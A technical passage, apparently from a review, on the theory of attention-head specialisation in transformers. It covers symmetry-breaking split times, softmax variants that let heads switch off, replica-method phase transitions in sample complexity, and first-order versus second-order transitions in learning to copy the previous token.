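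The conjecture about sharpness concerns the time of the split, $\tau^{\text{s}}$. Let $\eta$ set the size of the initial weights and $c$ be the rate at which the difference between the heads grows. The initial difference is a random number multiplied by $\eta/\sqrt D$, so

$$\tau^{\text{s}}\approx\frac1c\left[\ln\frac{\sqrt D}{\eta}+\text{a random term that does not grow with }D\right].$$

If we divide this time by $\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)$, the random term fades and every run should split at $1/c$. As in the two-weight network, the split looks sharper only because the wait before it gets longer. But here a larger $D$ alone lengthens the wait, so the sharpening comes from the size of the system, as a physicist's definition requires.

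Real networks are far from this limit. With two heads, the random term has a standard deviation of about 1.1. That is 24 percent of $\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)$ at $D=10{,}000$ and $\eta=1$, and still 12 percent at 100 million dimensions. Sagitova and colleagues also ran simulations with a 784-pixel handwritten digit as the signal. As they reduced the initial weights, the rescaled times converged to a different value for each digit.

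### Strong features first, in mixtures

In another version of the task, every $\theta_f$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\nu_f$. No feature is constant, so the heads learn nothing until they split. Near the start, the split along a feature grows at a rate proportional to the feature's strength. If one feature has strength 8 and another has strength 2, the overlap with the first can grow a hundredfold while the overlap with the second triples. The heads therefore learn the features one after another, from strongest to weakest, with a plateau before each. If two features are equally strong, the heads learn them at the same time.

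One might expect each head to end up with a feature of its own. With ordinary softmax, the heads learn combinations instead. Sagitova and colleagues calculated that once the heads have split along one feature, the split along the next tends to be perpendicular to it. For four heads and two features, the result is:

| Head | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + |
| 2 | + | − |
| 3 | − | + |
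| 4 | − | − |

The two columns are perpendicular, meaning that their row-by-row products sum to zero ($1-1-1+1=0$). Every head has specialised, but no single head is "the head for feature 1", so an experimenter who assigned one function to each head would misread this network.

The heads don't always divide evenly at first. With eight heads, for instance, random starting weights may put too many on one side of a feature. In the simulations, a misplaced head could later cross to the other side, which evened out the split and lowered the error.

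### Heads that cannot switch off

Ordinary softmax works poorly with specialised heads because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has the wrong sign for a sequence. The head then attends to noise and spoils the average. Sagitova and colleagues proved that the error can't reach zero if both a signal and its exact opposite can occur, however strong the signal is. Giving each head a fixed output weight doesn't solve this, because a head that is right for one sequence may be wrong for the next.

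One solution is softmax-1, which adds a constant to the denominator:

$$A_\ell=\frac{v\,e^{\chi_\ell}}{e^{b}+\sum_{\ell'}e^{\chi_{\ell'}}} .$$

Here $\chi_\ell$ is the score of token $\ell$. The head learns the number $b$, and all heads share the multiplier $v$. If all the scores are well below $b$, the head's output is close to zero. Sagitova and colleagues also derived a "Bayes-softmax", which divides every head's contribution by a total over all heads. The Bayes-softmax can match the best possible predictor that knows the true features if there are only a few possible signals and at least one head for each.

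The choice of softmax formula also changes what the heads learn. On the handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads learned blurred mixtures of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned recognisable single digits. Sagitova and colleagues removed heads from trained models with eight heads and four features. With any of the three formulas, they could remove about four heads without much harm. Removing further heads did more damage to the softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax models, because these relied on all the remaining heads together.

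### How much data the split requires

Catteau and colleagues asked a different question about the same task. Suppose a model can train for as long as it likes, but only on a fixed set of $N$ sequences. They looked for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2D}\lVert y_\mu-f(X_\mu)\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h\lVert k_h\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f(X_\mu)$ is the model's output for sequence $\mu$ and $y_\mu$ is the correct token. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They let $N$ and $D$ grow together, so the control parameter is the sample complexity $\alpha=N/D$.

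For the flipping spike with two heads, the best solution can be in one of three phases:

| Phase | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Equal | None | None |
| Symmetry broken but unspecialised | Equal | None | Positive |
| Specialised | Equal | Opposite signs | Positive |

With a strong enough penalty, increasing $\alpha$ takes the heads directly from the symmetric phase to the specialised one through a second-order phase transition in the strict sense. At the transition, their overlaps with the flipping feature start to grow continuously from zero, and the test error has a kink.

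With a weak penalty, the middle phase appears first. The two heads have different weights, but the difference is perpendicular to both features. The heads have fitted accidental patterns in the training sequences, which lowers the training error but doesn't help them find the flipping feature in new data. This phase also delays real specialisation, so the heads need more data to specialise if the penalty is too weak.

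These results come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that considers many copies of a network trained on the same data. Catteau and colleagues assume replica symmetry, meaning that any two different copies overlap to the same degree. Mathematicians have proved this for many convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, but the loss here isn't convex. The assumption needs the most scrutiny at low penalties, where the unspecialised but different heads appear. Networks that Catteau and colleagues trained in 6,000 dimensions also had such heads, so the evidence for this phase doesn't depend on the assumption alone.

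When the features vary around zero and have different strengths, more data produces a series of second-order transitions. The heads recover the strongest feature first, then the next, and each step lowers the test error. Before the first transition, the test error rises with more data because the heads are fitting noise. This strong-to-weak order also appears during training, but here it is a property of the best solution for each amount of data, not of the optimiser's path.

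The thresholds also depend on the model. An ideal statistical learner that knows how the data arose needs less data than the attention heads to begin recovering a feature. Its threshold is $\alpha=1/\nu_f^2$, which for strengths 5 and 4 gives 0.04 and 0.0625, or 160 and 250 sequences in 4,000 dimensions. At $\alpha=1$, the squared cosine between its estimate and the true direction would be 0.80 for the stronger feature and 0.75 for the weaker one.

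Catteau and colleagues tested whether the cascade also occurs in a less artificial setting, where tokens are correlated and the model predicts the next one, as language models do. They trained small transformers on sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. Models trained on larger datasets used more of the groups, but a finite experiment can't show whether the steps are true phase transitions.

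### Data seen and time spent

When a language model is trained on each text only once, training time and the amount of data rise together. A jump at a given step could mean that the optimiser took that long to leave a saddle point, or that the model had by then seen enough data for specialisation to be worthwhile. Catteau and colleagues found a limit of the single-location model in which one number determines both the time and data thresholds.

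They used the version without a constant feature, where zero weights are a saddle point. Let $m$ be the size of the split along the strongest feature, and let $C$ be the steepest downward curvature of the error in that direction, calculated for unlimited data. During online training, $m$ grows exponentially at rate $C$, so by the earlier calculation it reaches a small fixed size after a time of about $\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)/C$.

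For a fixed dataset and a strong penalty, the quantity to minimise is, near zero weights and after division by $D$,

$$\text{constant}+\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2 .$$

The penalty pushes the weights towards zero, and the data push them away. Zero stops being a minimum when $\alpha C$ exceeds $\lambda$. If $\tau^{\text{spec}}$ is the training time and $\alpha_c$ the sample complexity at which the heads specialise, then

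$$\frac{\tau^{\text{spec}}}{\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)}\to\frac1C,\qquad \frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda}\to\frac1C .$$

The result for time holds when $D$ goes to infinity and then $\eta$ goes to zero. The result for data holds when $\lambda$ goes to infinity and $\alpha$ grows in proportion.

From the second derivatives that Sagitova and colleagues calculated, the curvature at the start is

$$C=\frac{\nu_1(L-1)(L-2)}{H L^3}.$$

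Catteau and colleagues tested the correspondence with one feature of strength 8, two heads and five tokens, for which $C=0.384$ and $1/C\approx2.6$. With $\lambda=3$ and $D=5{,}000$, the heads should specialise when the dataset reaches about 39,000 sequences. In online training with $\eta=0.001$, they should specialise at about time 29. In the simulations, the heads specialised close to both predicted points.

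The two transitions share a constant and an instability, but different forces keep the heads from specialising. In this limit the penalty sets the data threshold, and halving $\lambda$ would halve the data required. An ideal learner could begin to recover this feature from about 78 sequences, 500 times fewer than the 39,000. Online training has no penalty and an unlimited supply of new sequences, so its delay comes entirely from the escape, not from a shortage of information.

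Outside this limit, the amount of data can matter more directly. In the symmetric phase, the best solution for the dataset has identical heads, so further training on the same data shouldn't produce useful specialisation. Experiments with fixed datasets, such as the one on BERT, can therefore show an effect of dataset size that an ordinary training curve can't. Specialisation requires a number of sequences proportional to $D$ with a fixed dataset, but more than $D\ln D$ in online training, so for large $D$ a model that can reuse its data needs less of it.

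### A jump for softmax, a kink for linear attention

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a single head that has to copy the previous token, which is the first step of an induction head. A single head has no permutation symmetry to break, so the theory describes how one head acquires a function, not how several heads acquire different ones.

Each sequence contains $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size $V$. They calculated the Bayesian posterior over the head's attention patterns for different numbers $P$ of training sequences. Two order parameters describe the most probable pattern, one for uniform attention across positions and one for attention to the previous position.

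With 25 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of five, ordinary softmax attention stays nearly uniform until $P$ reaches about 300. Then, in a first-order transition, the most probable pattern jumps to copying and the loss drops abruptly.

A small calculation shows how the softmax can cause a jump. Suppose there are 1,000 positions, and the right one has a score $x$ while the others score 0. Choose $x$ to maximise

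$$W\,\frac{e^x}{e^x+999}-x^2 ,$$

where $W$ stands for the influence of the data and $x^2$ for the cost of large weights. At $W=85$ the best score is 0.04, which gives the right position 0.1 percent of the attention. At $W=87$ the best score is 8.0, which gives it about 75 percent. A moderate score such as 4 is never the best choice, because it costs a lot but still leaves almost all the attention on the other positions. (The theory of Lavie and colleagues uses a more complicated reward for fitting the data.)

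Here the best score itself jumps, unlike in the effect where softmax makes steady growth in a score look like a jump in attention.

Linear attention, whose weights can be zero or negative, first goes through a second-order transition, where it begins to attend equally to all positions. The calculated transition is at about 23 sequences, although Lavie and colleagues give about 100 when they describe the experiments. Copying then develops around $P=322$ through a crossover, a smooth change without a true jump or kink.

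The symmetry of linear attention explains the kink. Reversing the signs of both the attention pattern and the output weights leaves the output unchanged, so the head can move away from the solution with no attention in two equivalent ways. Once it has moved in one of these ways, the symmetry is broken and cannot cause a second transition.

For long sequences, the amount of data needed for copying grows as $L\ln^2L$ with softmax attention and as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ with linear attention. Softmax needs less data once sequences are long enough, but its advantage grows slowly with length. Going from 25 to 100 tokens raises both expressions about eightfold.

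Lavie and colleagues trained networks with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, and their results agreed well with the theory. For linear attention, they ran several networks at each $P$ and reported those that reached the global minimum. With softmax, every run reached the global minimum. This is a little surprising because near a first-order transition a network can get stuck in the old solution, as in Biehl and colleagues' committee machines.

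They conclude that copying in softmax models appears without any warning signal. Their calculation doesn't establish this for a single training run, because it compares separate networks with different amounts of data. During one run, a head's score still has to pass through the values between 0 and 8, so someone measuring it directly might see it grow.

Catteau and colleagues also use softmax, but their specialisation transitions are second-order, so softmax doesn't always produce a first-order transition. A likely reason for the difference is that the heads in their model can split in two mirror-image ways, whereas copying the previous token has no mirror image. Lavie and colleagues also let the sequences become very long, which makes it harder to concentrate attention on one position, while Catteau and colleagues keep the length fixed.

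### Heads that learn regression

Two other theories use linear regression from examples, the task that Hoogland and colleagues' second model learned. In a 2025 paper on linear attention, Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe found saddle-to-saddle dynamics in which heads align one after another with the main directions in which the inputs vary. This agrees with the strong-to-weak order in the single-location model.

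Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, analysed softmax heads trained on several regression tasks at once. They proved that training has three phases. During a warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialise in one task. In a short emergence phase, this specialisation becomes strong and the loss drops quickly. In the final phase, the weights converge. The initial weights determine which task each head specialises in.

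Their result requires more heads than tasks and a special initialisation, in which each head has identical query and key weights that are already aligned with the structure of the tasks. When the numbers of heads and tasks are equal, the best single-head model's error is larger by a factor of $H$, the number of heads. In their illustration, the heads learn three equally strong tasks in a single drop in the loss. The single-location model also predicts that heads learn equally strong features together.

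| Theory | Attention | What increases | Course of the change | Final role of a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagitova and colleagues | Softmax, several heads | Training time | A common phase, then one split after another | A mixture of features |
| Catteau and colleagues | Softmax, several heads | Amount of data | Second-order transitions, strongest feature first | A mixture of features |
| Lavie and colleagues | Softmax, one head | Amount of data | First-order transition | Copying |
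| Lavie and colleagues | Linear, one head | Amount of data | Second-order transition, then a crossover | Copying |
| Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe | Linear, several heads | Training time | One head after another | One direction |
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | Softmax, several heads | Training time | Slow warm-up, then a quick drop | One task |

The theories differ most on what individual heads learn. In these two regression models, each head learns a single direction or task, but in the single-location model with ordinary softmax, it learns a mixture. Even for regression, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a regime in which softmax heads handle several tasks in superposition, depending on the number of heads and tasks. Sagitova and colleagues note that spare heads become harmless in the regression models as the size grows, but keep adding noise in their own model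 unless the attention formula can switch them off.

Some of these differences may come from simplifications that seem harmless. Many theorists merge the query and key matrices into one, which doesn't change what a head can compute. But *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) points out that merged and separate matrices led to markedly different training dynamics in Zhang and colleagues' work on linear attention. Lavie and colleagues use a merged matrix and show that this doesn't affect the prior over attention patterns in very wide networks, but their result applies to the Bayesian calculation, not to the path an optimiser takes. The single-location model simplifies each head further by replacing both matrices with one trainable vector.

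All the solved models have a single layer of attention, and the single-location model also has fixed values. This removes one cause of abrupt change that Singh and colleagues found in induction circuits, where each part learns slowly until the others work. A head that only has to learn where to attend doesn't depend on another part in this way, so its plateau comes from the symmetry between signs or between heads. Lavie and colleagues propose studying a two-layer model next, to find out whether the copying transition stays first-order when an induction head depends on it.
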